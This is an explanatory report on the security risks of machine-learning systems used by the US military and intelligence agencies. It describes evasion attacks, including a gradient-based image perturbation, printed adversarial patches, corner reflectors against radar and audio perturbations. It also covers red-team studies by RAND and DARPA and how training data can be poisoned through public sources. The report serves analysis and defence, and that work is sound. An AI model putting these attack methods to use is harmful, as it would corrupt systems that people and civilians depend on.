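# Cybersecurity risks of machine learning in military and intelligence use, and how governments assess the exposure of civilians

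## What do militaries and intelligence agencies use machine learning for, and how can it be attacked?

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to find vehicles in satellite pictures, sort intercepted signals, propose targets and draft reports. It also gives opponents new ways to interfere. Someone who understands how such a system reacts to its inputs may be able to make it mistake one object for another, extract secrets it retained from training, or slow it until it is useless. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. The field overlaps with ordinary computer security, but many of the attacks do not require breaking into a computer.

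### How a model is made and put to work

The trained part of a machine-learning system is the model, a mathematical function that turns an input (such as the pixels of a photograph) into an output (such as the label "truck", with a score of 93%). The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2020) put the number of parameters at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions.

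Engineers first train a model on a collection of examples, which people label with the right answer for most recognition tasks. A program runs an example through the model, compares the output with the label and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole collection many times. For a model f with parameters θ and loss L, training looks for the θ that minimizes the average of L(f(x; θ), y) over all examples x and labels y. This procedure can't distinguish useful patterns from accidental ones, so if every tank in the collection happens to stand on snow, the model may come to rely on snow to identify tanks.

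The collections can be very large. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, describes an unclassified store of nearly 200 terabytes and 1.4 million images (NGA, 2025). Much of it comes from commercial satellite firms, and government, industry and university users build and train models on it.

Once the model does well enough on examples held back for testing, engineers deploy it. Some freeze its parameters, while others keep updating them with new data. The deployed model is one component of a larger system. It receives data from sensors, and one model may handle video while another handles radar. A further model may combine their outputs, and a person may accept or reject the result before anything happens. An attack that fools one model therefore may not make the whole system fail. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving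 car whose camera system misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop because its laser has detected crossing traffic. However, having more components also gives an attacker more targets, and some systems depend entirely on a single vulnerable component.

### Current uses and their scale

Imagery analysis is the use with the fullest public record. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military work, starting with imagery because there was more of it than analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Maven's computer-vision models search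 satellite images and drone video and draw a box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery side in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, across more than 35 software tools, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The pressure to automate will probably grow, because the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, as Bredenkamp told a committee of the House of Representatives in 2026 (*LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*).

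Signals processing is much harder to see from outside. Models can sort radio and radar emissions by type of transmitter or turn recorded speech into searchable text, but agencies publish very little about how much of this they do. The public information covers how signals are combined with other sources. CSIS lists signals intelligence, ground-based radar and synthetic aperture radar (which makes images through cloud and darkness) among the sources that can inform a targeting decision. Citing Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, it also reports that US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. That figure does not measure how much of the signals traffic a model handles before a person sees it.

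The Maven Smart System, the software platform that Palantir built on this work, also recommends targets. When a user selects an object that a model has detected, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effect on the same screen. This makes it a decision-support system, in which people make the decisions but choose from a list drawn up by software.

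Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly in 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in late September. By March, every US combatant command (the regional and functional headquarters that run operations) already had the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps opened it to the entire service on 1 October, and it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

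These figures come from the officials who run and promote the system, and they cover volume and speed but not error rates. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without a loss of judgement, but the measurement it finds most striking is about staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an exercise in which one unit cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. These savings may help in war, but they also leave fewer people, with less time, to notice a strange output.

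Other countries use similar systems. According to CSIS, NATO allies also use Maven, and Israel's military said publicly in November 2023 that it was using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets in Gaza at a fast pace.

General-purpose chatbots have spread furthest. They are built on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly and can therefore answer questions, summarise and draft. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini, and at the end of August 2026 the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Mazol said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day,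 compared with roughly 80,000 users of any generative AI in the department before the present administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A report published a day later cited another official's figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A single week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the service, so one of the figures is out of date or measures something different.

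GenAI.mil was first used for back-office work, but by the spring staff had built 100,000 "agents" on it, programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps on its own. Mazol said the department would extend advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. Maven already uses language models to answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

### The kinds of attack

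Computer security specialists sort harm into three kinds. A system loses integrity when someone's interference makes it give wrong results, confidentiality when information reaches people who should not have it, and availability when the people who depend on it cannot get timely and reliable service.

All three carry over to machine learning. The standard classification of attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens, and what the attacker controls and knows. It uses "privacy" for what the rest of computer security calls confidentiality.

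| Attack | Main harm | Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Deployment | Alters what a working model receives so that it gives a wrong output |
| Targeted data poisoning | Integrity | Training | Plants material that makes the model wrong about a few chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Integrity | Training, then deployment | Hides a behaviour in the model, then shows it the trigger |
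| Prompt injection | Integrity | Deployment | Hides instructions in text that a language model will read |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | Deployment | Puts questions to a model and builds a copy from the answers |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Deployment | Works out whether a given record was in the training data |
| Data reconstruction | Confidentiality | Deployment | Recovers the content of training data from the model's behaviour |
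| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Availability | Training | Spoils so much of what the model learns that nobody can rely on it |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Deployment | Sends inputs that consume unusual amounts of time or power |

Some attacks fit more than one category. Data poisoning falls under integrity or availability, depending on whether the attacker wants a few particular errors or a general breakdown. Prompt injection can fall under all three categories, because a language model that follows a stranger's instructions might falsify a summary, send out a document or stop working. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues add a category for misuse, in which an attacker tries to get around the developer's restrictions on a model.

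The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say white-box attacks are worth studying to test against the worst case. Most real opponents would probably fall between the two, such as a state that knows a good deal about a drone's model because it has captured the drone or stolen files from the manufacturer.

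### A castle becomes a triceratops

Lohn built an evasion attack to show how easy it is to do. He used a photograph of Healy Hall, a grey stone building with towers on Georgetown's campus. A common image classifier labelled it "castle" with a score of 85.8%, followed by "palace" at 3.17% and "monastery" at 2.4%. "Castle" was a reasonable answer because the classifier had no category for schools or universities. After the attack, the photograph looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with a score of 99.9%.

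The method turns training around. In training, a program holds the example fixed and adjusts the parameters. Here the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the example. The attacker first picks the false label, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture: a list that gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would move the output towards "triceratops" and how strongly it would do so. Then each pixel takes a small step that way. In its usual form one step reads

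x_new = clip( x − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), "triceratops") ) )

where x is the current picture, α is the size of the step, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has strayed further than a limit ε from its original value. The attacker repeats the step until the label flips. The technique's name is projected gradient descent, and Lohn used the version that caps the largest change to any one pixel.

Suppose the limit were 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A pixel at 120 could then end anywhere between 112 and 128, which few people would notice. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical size for such classifiers, holds 150,528 brightness values, and the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each one. Each change moves the score only slightly, but the effects add up because they all push it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would largely cancel out. This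 is also why Lohn considers image models so vulnerable, as every pixel is an input that an attacker can use. Models with only a few inputs give an attacker fewer values to change.

Lohn's team made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. Each took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second on a free online service.

The Healy Hall demonstration was a white-box attack on a small, public model, and the attackers edited the image file itself. Attackers in a war may have neither advantage. Lohn compares the first to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. Without an exact copy, an attacker can still doctor a picture to fool one classifier, and it has a good chance of fooling others that the attacker has never examined. Making them all answer "triceratops" in particular is harder, but that may not matter for hiding a missile launcher,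 since any wrong label will do. The second advantage is harder to replace, because an enemy who can only paint a roof or lay out a decoy needs a change that still works at different distances and angles and in different weather. The demonstration is good evidence that the weakness exists and is easy to exploit under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about any particular system in the field.

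### Why retraining is not patching

Programmers can usually trace a vulnerability in ordinary software to particular lines of code, correct them and release an update. A machine learning model has no such lines to correct. The error that made a model label a picture of Healy Hall as a dinosaur comes from the combined effect of all the model's parameters, most of which also help it label other pictures correctly.

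The developers can retrain the model on the doctored photograph with its correct label, and the new model might well classify that photograph correctly. But retraining only moves the boundary between "castle" and "triceratops", so the attacker can run the same 20 lines of code against the new model. Lohn writes that even well-trained models have a seemingly infinite supply of such imperfections, which he compares to flaws in hardware, and that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. Also, a defence that works against an attacker who limits the average change per pixel can fail against one who limits the maximum change.

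Lohn wrote that in 2020, and later literature has not overturned it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that modern cryptography often rests on algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers mostly adopt countermeasures because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they do not.

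Fixing a model takes even longer under military conditions. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Replacing a model is also hard. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company whose language model Maven used, Undersecretary Emil Michael said that the department had depended on that one supplier and that fitting another model into classified systems took a lot of work. The dispute was over contract terms, not security, but the department would face the same delay if it discovered a serious weakness in a deployed model.

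### Attacks from outside the network

Most computer defences are designed to keep intruders out and detect those who get in, but several attacks on machine learning models don't require a break-in. An enemy can manipulate a model's input by changing what its sensors observe, for example by painting a surface or putting a sticker on a road. Developers often start from public data, where anyone who can publish can try to plant harmful examples. An attacker may need only to observe a model's inputs and outputs to copy it.

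Lohn gives an example from antivirus software. An attacker who plans to release a malicious program first distributes a harmless one that resembles it. The antivirus model learns to classify similar code as safe, so it lets the malicious version through. The attacker prepares all this without entering the victim's network, and every file the model learns from is what it appears to be.

Such attacks can still be hard to carry out. Lohn says the code is simple, but the attacker also has to get the altered input to the right system at the right moment and have it produce the intended result. He expects that difficulty to vary from case to case.

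### Error, attack and exposure

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. In 2020 Twitter's system for spotting misleading posts about COVID-19 flagged one that asked people not to "give oxygen" to an idea about strong AI. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their classification, along with conventional intrusions into the computers that run a model, although a real system is vulnerable to both.

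Whether a model mislabels a house through ordinary error or because of an attack makes no difference to the person whose house it is, but it matters a great deal to the people who assess the system. They can estimate ordinary error by testing the model on a fair sample of the cases it will be used on. If it is wrong on 1 in 100, they can expect about that rate as long as conditions stay the same. But a good test score is not evidence that the model can resist attack, because an attacker looks for inputs on which it fails and supplies those. A model with 99% accuracy in testing may fail nearly every time against someone who has prepared.

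Four terms help to keep the parts of the problem separate. A threat is somebody with a reason and the means to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could use. The consequence is what follows if the attempt succeeds. Exposure is the harm that people could suffer if a system fails or is attacked, given how many are within its reach and how likely the failure is. As a first approximation,

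exposure = chance of failure × number of people within reach × average harm to each

and the chance of failure has to include both ordinary error and attack. Vassilev and colleagues define risk along similar lines, as the extent to which an event threatens something together with the severity of the outcome. They decline to recommend how much of it anyone should accept, because that depends too heavily on the use.

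A film-recommendation service and a targeting system may contain much the same vulnerability, but hardly anyone has a reason to attack the first, while Lohn expects well-resourced and highly motivated adversaries to attack national security systems. In the stop sign example, the laser reduces the consequence of a misreading without removing the vulnerability. Lohn doubts that anyone will soon fix the models themselves, so he puts most of his hope in safeguards of this kind, including redundant components and people who can intervene. Shrinking targeting cells from thousands of staff to about 20 conflicts with that advice because it leaves fewer people to intervene.

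Lohn's primer is an early description of these risks as a problem for government. He asked policymakers to understand the threats well enough to judge the dangers to "the nation, its military and intelligence arms, and its civilians". He wrote that the exposure may be acceptable in some cases and not in others, and that technical understanding has to inform the choice. He did not ask officials to ban machine learning, since other software has vulnerabilities too, and he thought the United States should be cautious about attacking machine learning systems itself.

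He wrote almost two years before ChatGPT was released, and his list of attacks does not include prompt injection. The primer also gives no method for making the judgement it calls for. It mentions civilians alongside soldiers and spies, but does not explain how a model can put civilians who have never used it at risk, or who should count the civilians exposed.

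## Can an enemy fool the sensors?

An enemy in the field can rarely edit the image file, as Lohn did with the castle, so it usually has to make a camera, radar or microphone record something misleading. An army can use this kind of evasion attack to make the other side's model miss a real missile launcher (a false negative), or to make it report a launcher where there isn't one (a false positive) so that the other side wastes missiles.

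Armies used nets, smoke, paint, inflatable tanks and jamming to hide from and mislead their enemies long before machine learning, and these tricks work on people as well as on software. A printed pattern on a jeep's roof can make a detector overlook the jeep, though a person would still recognize it. Only this kind of failure comes from the model itself. Whether an enemy would use such a pattern depends on how well the older tricks, which cost less, already work.

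### How much the attacker has to know

In 2022 RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how practical such attacks are. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, including Lohn, imagined US forces searching for one valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted speech. They assumed the enemy could alter what the sensors observed but could not get into the network, because an intruder there would have more destructive options. They tested only hiding and left decoys for later work, so their findings don't cover false positives.

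The team first trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, ships and dogs. It labelled 73% of clean test pictures correctly. They then attacked it with a one-step method related to Lohn's. An attacker without the model had to train a substitute, use it to work out how to alter the pictures, and hope that the altered pictures would fool the real model too.

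| What the attacker had | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common labels is right 10% of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing brought the model's accuracy close to chance. Secrecy kept accuracy about 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose another 2 points. These results are for one simple model, and the attacker could change every pixel, but they suggest that secrecy alone won't stop an enemy who can deliver the altered picture.

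### A jeep in the desert

Delivering the attack turned out to be the hard part. The team printed adversarial patches, posters whose colours a program had optimised to disrupt a detector. They fixed some to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route, then drove it around a remote property of dense foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. Three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, searched the video. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors.

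When the researchers pasted the patches into image files, detection rates fell to nearly zero for every model. Printed patches were much less effective. At 100 feet, in the examples the team published, they made the detectors report two objects where there was one jeep, so an analyst would still have seen boxes on it. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

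The limit exists because a camera averages whatever falls within one pixel. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this as a ratio:

ρ = R × g / s

Here R is the number of dots across the patch, s is its width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a 2-metre patch of 256 dots, filmed at 5.6 cm per pixel, 256 × 0.056 / 2 is about 7, so roughly seven dots in a row blend into each pixel. The patch is only 36 pixels wide in the picture. At twice the height with the same lens, it would be 18 pixels wide.

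The patches' effect therefore depends on the number of pixels on the target, and height is only a proxy for that. A longer lens would make the pattern visible again along with everything else, so the 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patches. Zhang and colleagues extrapolated their result to aircraft at 25,000 feet and up to 250 km away, and concluded that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields. That probably overstates the size needed when the aircraft carries a powerful lens. But the defender still has an advantage wherever the image is sharp enough to recognise a vehicle and too coarse to show the pattern on it.

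An outdoor test from the year before had shown patches working from higher up. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tall building and a drone. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reprints the results and gives the heights as about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). From the building, the detector's average score for a patched car was 20% to 34% of its score without the patch. From the drone, it was 21% to 75%.

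Suppose a detector reports anything that scores above 0.5. A car that normally scores 0.9 would go unreported if its score fell to 34% of normal, or 0.31. At 75% of normal, it would score about 0.67 and still be found. The 2021 test therefore rules out 100 feet as a general ceiling. It also fits the idea that patches weaken with distance, although the cars and scenes differed between the two heights.

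### What the pattern adds

Woo and Lee ran their own digital tests and included a control that many such studies leave out. They measured the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds and labels objects. The score was 56 on clean pictures, 6 with an optimised patch on the roof, and 20 with the control, a random pattern of the same size. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but for roof patches, covering the roof with a random pattern was enough to cause 36 of the 50 lost points.

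Shrestha and colleagues found something similar in simulation. They designed a roof decal using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and first tested it on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Over all heights and angles, the decal defeated the model 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. From nearly overhead, the decal's success rate fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to under 4% at 50–63 metres. Against four detectors that draw boxes, as Maven's do, the decal never beat a same-sized control by more than 2.6 percentage points.

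Shrestha and colleagues also worked out why a decal is so much weaker than the attack on the castle. Lohn's attacker knew the exact picture the model would receive. When they gave themselves the same advantage and made a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, with no limit on colours, every patch succeeded. On average the model lost 95% of the vehicle's pixels, about half of them outside the patch. In the same pictures, a single printable decal that had to serve for every vehicle and view made the model lose 28% of the vehicle's pixels, nearly all directly underneath the decal, so it worked mostly by covering parts of the vehicle.

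The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. The decal never fooled the detector in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. But a decal that worked 13.3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing in all 21 pairs (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05), so this small sample can't rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation predicted for views from nearly overhead.

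Shrestha and colleagues draw some support from two other studies that found a gap between results on the computer and results in the field. One appears to come from the RAND team, and the other is by Woo and Lee, whose outdoor figures date from 2021. The two studies therefore seem to add no outdoor evidence beyond the tests on RAND's jeep and the three cars.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues gave another argument against patches on moving vehicles. If a patch works on 99% of video frames, the model has a 1% chance of detecting the vehicle in each frame. The expected wait for a detection is then 1/0.01 = 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. The chance of staying hidden for n frames is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% after ten seconds (300 frames). The team argued that clever software could join these brief detections into a track.

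The calculation is right if the frames fail independently, a condition that appears in one of the study's endnotes. But successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. If the result can change only when the view does, say every ten seconds, the model gets one independent chance in that time instead of 300, and the expected wait becomes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The same average success rate could also mean that the patch works from 99% of directions, in which case the model never finds the vehicle if the drone stays in one of them.

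Shrestha and colleagues' photographs provide some direct evidence of this clustering. The 21 pairs came from only seven poses. The decal lowered the detector's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.01 in six of the poses but by 0.15 in the seventh.

The estimate also assumes that one detection is enough. Detectors give false alarms, so a tracking program may require several detections close together. If it requires three in a group of five frames, the chance that a group meets the requirement is about 1 in 100,000, even if the frames are independent, and the expected wait is nearly five hours.

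Movement helps the defender because a drone that circles a vehicle sees it from new angles and in new light. The 99% assumption was also generous, given how RAND's own patches performed. But the important number is how many different views the model gets, which can't be worked out from the frame rate. The loss of detail with distance is a much stronger argument against patches on vehicles than the 3.3-second figure.

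### Heat and laser sensors

Thermal cameras form pictures from heat, so an attacker has to change how warm a surface looks, and ordinary ink is not enough. Researchers have studied this mostly with pedestrians. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes physical patches for attacking infrared pedestrian detectors, and its data include only people more than 120 pixels tall. At that size, each pixel covers at most 1.4 cm of a person 1.7 metres tall, which is at least four times finer than in the aerial example above. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) also targets the recognition of people. This work is most relevant to cameras near the ground, such as those on a sentry post or a robot vehicle, and much less relevant to a sensor several kilometres up.

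Lidar measures shapes by timing reflected laser pulses, and research on attacking it grew out of work on driverless cars. The thermal-image study cites earlier attacks that used physical objects to confuse lidar, including one against a system that combined lidar with a camera. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that merge visible and infrared images. Zhang and colleagues wrote that attacks were limited to one type of sensor, which is no longer true, but they were considering a harder combination. A printed poster that fools a camera has no effect on radar or a radio intercept, so an enemy still needs a separate method for each sensor to fool all three at once.

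### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar images are difficult for untrained people to read, so using a model to interpret them is attractive. But an attacker can use other materials against radar, such as a corner reflector, which is three metal plates set at right angles that send a radar pulse straight back to its source. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright as a surface of 500 square metres.

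Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors and added them to radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. Their detector's mean average precision was 57% on the unaltered pictures. It fell to 32% when a reflector sat at the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57% when reflectors were scattered at random. After they retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56%. They judged reflectors a poor way to hide, since a bright spot also attracts attention and may lead the other side to send a camera.

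The retraining result depends on the defender knowing about the trick, and nothing alerts the defender when the model misses a vehicle. The team also expected that a larger reflector, or several together, could hide a scene completely. That would hide it from a human analyst too, so it counts as conventional concealment. They concluded much the same about transmitters that send false radar echoes, because these exploit the radar and would also deceive people.

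Later attacks have been tested only on computers. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates corner reflectors designed to work from many angles, reports that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a model that recognises targets in radar images. Papers in the field often call their attacks "physical" because they simulate the physics of the reflection. An enemy may have tested such attacks in secret, but the published evidence doesn't show how well they would work against a real radar.

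### Speech

For intercepted speech, RAND compared a sophisticated attack with some crude ones. The sophisticated method, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018, adds noise too faint to notice so that transcription software writes down a phrase the attacker chose. The team recorded someone saying "we plan on retreating" and altered the clip. It sounded the same to a listener, but the software transcribed it as "continue forward".

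They then tried the clips on a model that identifies who is speaking, using recordings of 100 people in Mandarin. The model identified the right speaker 82% of the time on unaltered clips. Carlini and Wagner's method reduced that to 70%. Lowering the volume reduced it to 75%, adding static to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second) to 32%. Cutting the sampling rate by 10% seriously reduced accuracy, even though a person could not hear the difference.

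The comparison was uneven because Carlini and Wagner designed their method to fool transcription, but the RAND team measured it on speaker identification. The team confirmed that the method could reach 100% success at fooling transcription. It was impractical in the field because it required full knowledge of the model and stopped working once the team played the audio into a microphone and sent it by radio. The radio link also added so much static that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered clips.

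Zhang and colleagues were less dismissive of attacks on speech systems than of other attacks, and thought they could be approaching practical use. They described a newer attack called FAKEBOB, for which an attacker needs only the model's answers. It had succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests over the air, although these were done in quiet rooms with the speaker and microphone side by side.

### Wood, tyres and drones that find their own targets

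Many deceptions in the war in Ukraine have required no knowledge of machine learning. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told reporters that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. By their account, Russian drone crews spotted the copies and passed on the positions, so the decoys fooled people. The officials had an interest in telling the story, but it shows how a false positive can benefit the defender when the decoy costs far less than the missile.

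Russia has also laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. A person looking at a picture can still recognise the bomber, but in September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft under tyres. She gave no error rates. Her command had used such models earlier that year to help find targets in Iraq and Syria.

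The tyres and the slowed-down speech are both simple changes that require no mathematics or access to the model. Both affect a model much more than a person, probably because the model's training examples contained nothing like them. One of the three detectors often labelled RAND's jeep a building even when it had no patch on it, which hints at the same cause.

Such errors are more serious when drones recognise their own targets, and jamming is a strong reason to build drones that do. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, lists satellite-navigation jamming and communications blackouts among the factors shaping combat in Ukraine. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. A drone that loses contact with its pilot must either abandon its mission or continue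 by itself. Ukraine's security service said that some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. That account does not show how well the drones would have coped with disguised aircraft.

### What SABER set out to measure

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme in 2025 because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model (*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team that attacks working military systems in the settings where soldiers would use them.

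*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a robot ground vehicle by confusing its perception. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at a reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team may combine physical objects, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, as long as the harm comes through the AI, so jamming that only cuts a radio link doesn't count. SABER also covers computer intrusion, which the earlier RAND study excluded.

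The programme scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle slows from 20 km/h to 10, so that P is 0.5, and T and C are also 0.5. With equal weights, R is 2. If the red team later does the same damage in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 3. The score therefore captures something that a success rate misses, namely whether an enemy could afford the attack. Bastian wanted the red team to beat its starting score by 40% by the end of each nine-month exercise.

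Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme runs for 24 months, so it can't finish before mid-2027. DARPA describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown, and Bastian's briefing said nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. That is reassuring if it reflects a lack of successful attacks, but worrying if it reflects a lack of tests. A year after RAND's study, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) counted attacks on AI among the realistic threats to US Air Force systems.

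### Where RAND's finding still holds

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are a smaller risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply, because an enemy usually has a cheaper method that works better. This still looks right for high-altitude surveillance, especially where several kinds of sensor cover the same ground. Newer experiments on aerial images mostly support it. Printed patterns become less effective with distance, and much of the remaining effect comes from covering the vehicle.

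The finding is much less safe to apply to small drones that attack what they recognise. A drone that closes from 80 metres to 20 gets four times as many pixels across the target, so a pattern that was blurred at first may become sharp before the drone strikes. The drone may also have only one camera and no working link to a person. RAND's patches confused detectors at 100 feet (about 30 metres), which falls within that approach. An enemy still needs a pattern that works from the drone's angle, and Shrestha and colleagues' roof decal failed in all 80 simulated views from more than 60 degrees off the vertical. It is too early to call these drones either secure or easy to fool, because tests like SABER's have not yet produced results.

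RAND's evidence on speech was already mixed in 2022, and the work on radar is still limited to simulations. The study did not test decoys.

The study should also have given more attention to the danger that the cheaper methods pose to the model. Zhang and colleagues mention them mainly as a reason not to worry about sophisticated attacks. An analyst could easily recognise a bomber under tyres, but may never see the picture if the model misses the bomber. In RAND's scenario, people could look at only a small part of the incoming data, and they reviewed the objects that the models had already detected.

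## Can an enemy corrupt the data a model learns from or consults?

An enemy can poison a model's training data months before the model is used, and in another country, whereas fooling a sensor requires something in front of it at the moment it records. Every copy of the finished model then carries the error. An enemy can also plant false material in a source the model consults while it works, such as a website or a document store, without touching the training data. Experiments show that poisoning works on language models under favourable conditions. It is much less clear how easily an enemy could poison a military system, because that depends on who can reach the data.

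### Who could alter the data

Suppose an agency wants a model that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures. It collects pictures, has people mark the launchers in them, stores the results, trains the model and retrains it as new pictures arrive. Later the agency may let the model consult reports and websites.

| Stage | Who could alter the data | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who publishes material the developers gather, or a commercial supplier | None to the developers' network |
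| Labelling | Staff or contractors who mark the examples | A job at the labelling firm, or a stolen account |
| Storage | An insider or an intruder | Permission to change files |
| Training | Engineers, or whoever supplies their code and starting model | Control of the training computers, or of something the engineers download |
| Later updates | Users whose corrections feed back into training, or enemy forces who appear in new pictures | Ordinary use, or a place in front of the sensor |
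| Lookup during use | Anyone who can publish or file a document that the system searches | None to the model |

Public collections of training data are the easiest for an enemy to reach. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, whoever buys it next controls what developers download from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others that demonstrated this weakness and a similar one in Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

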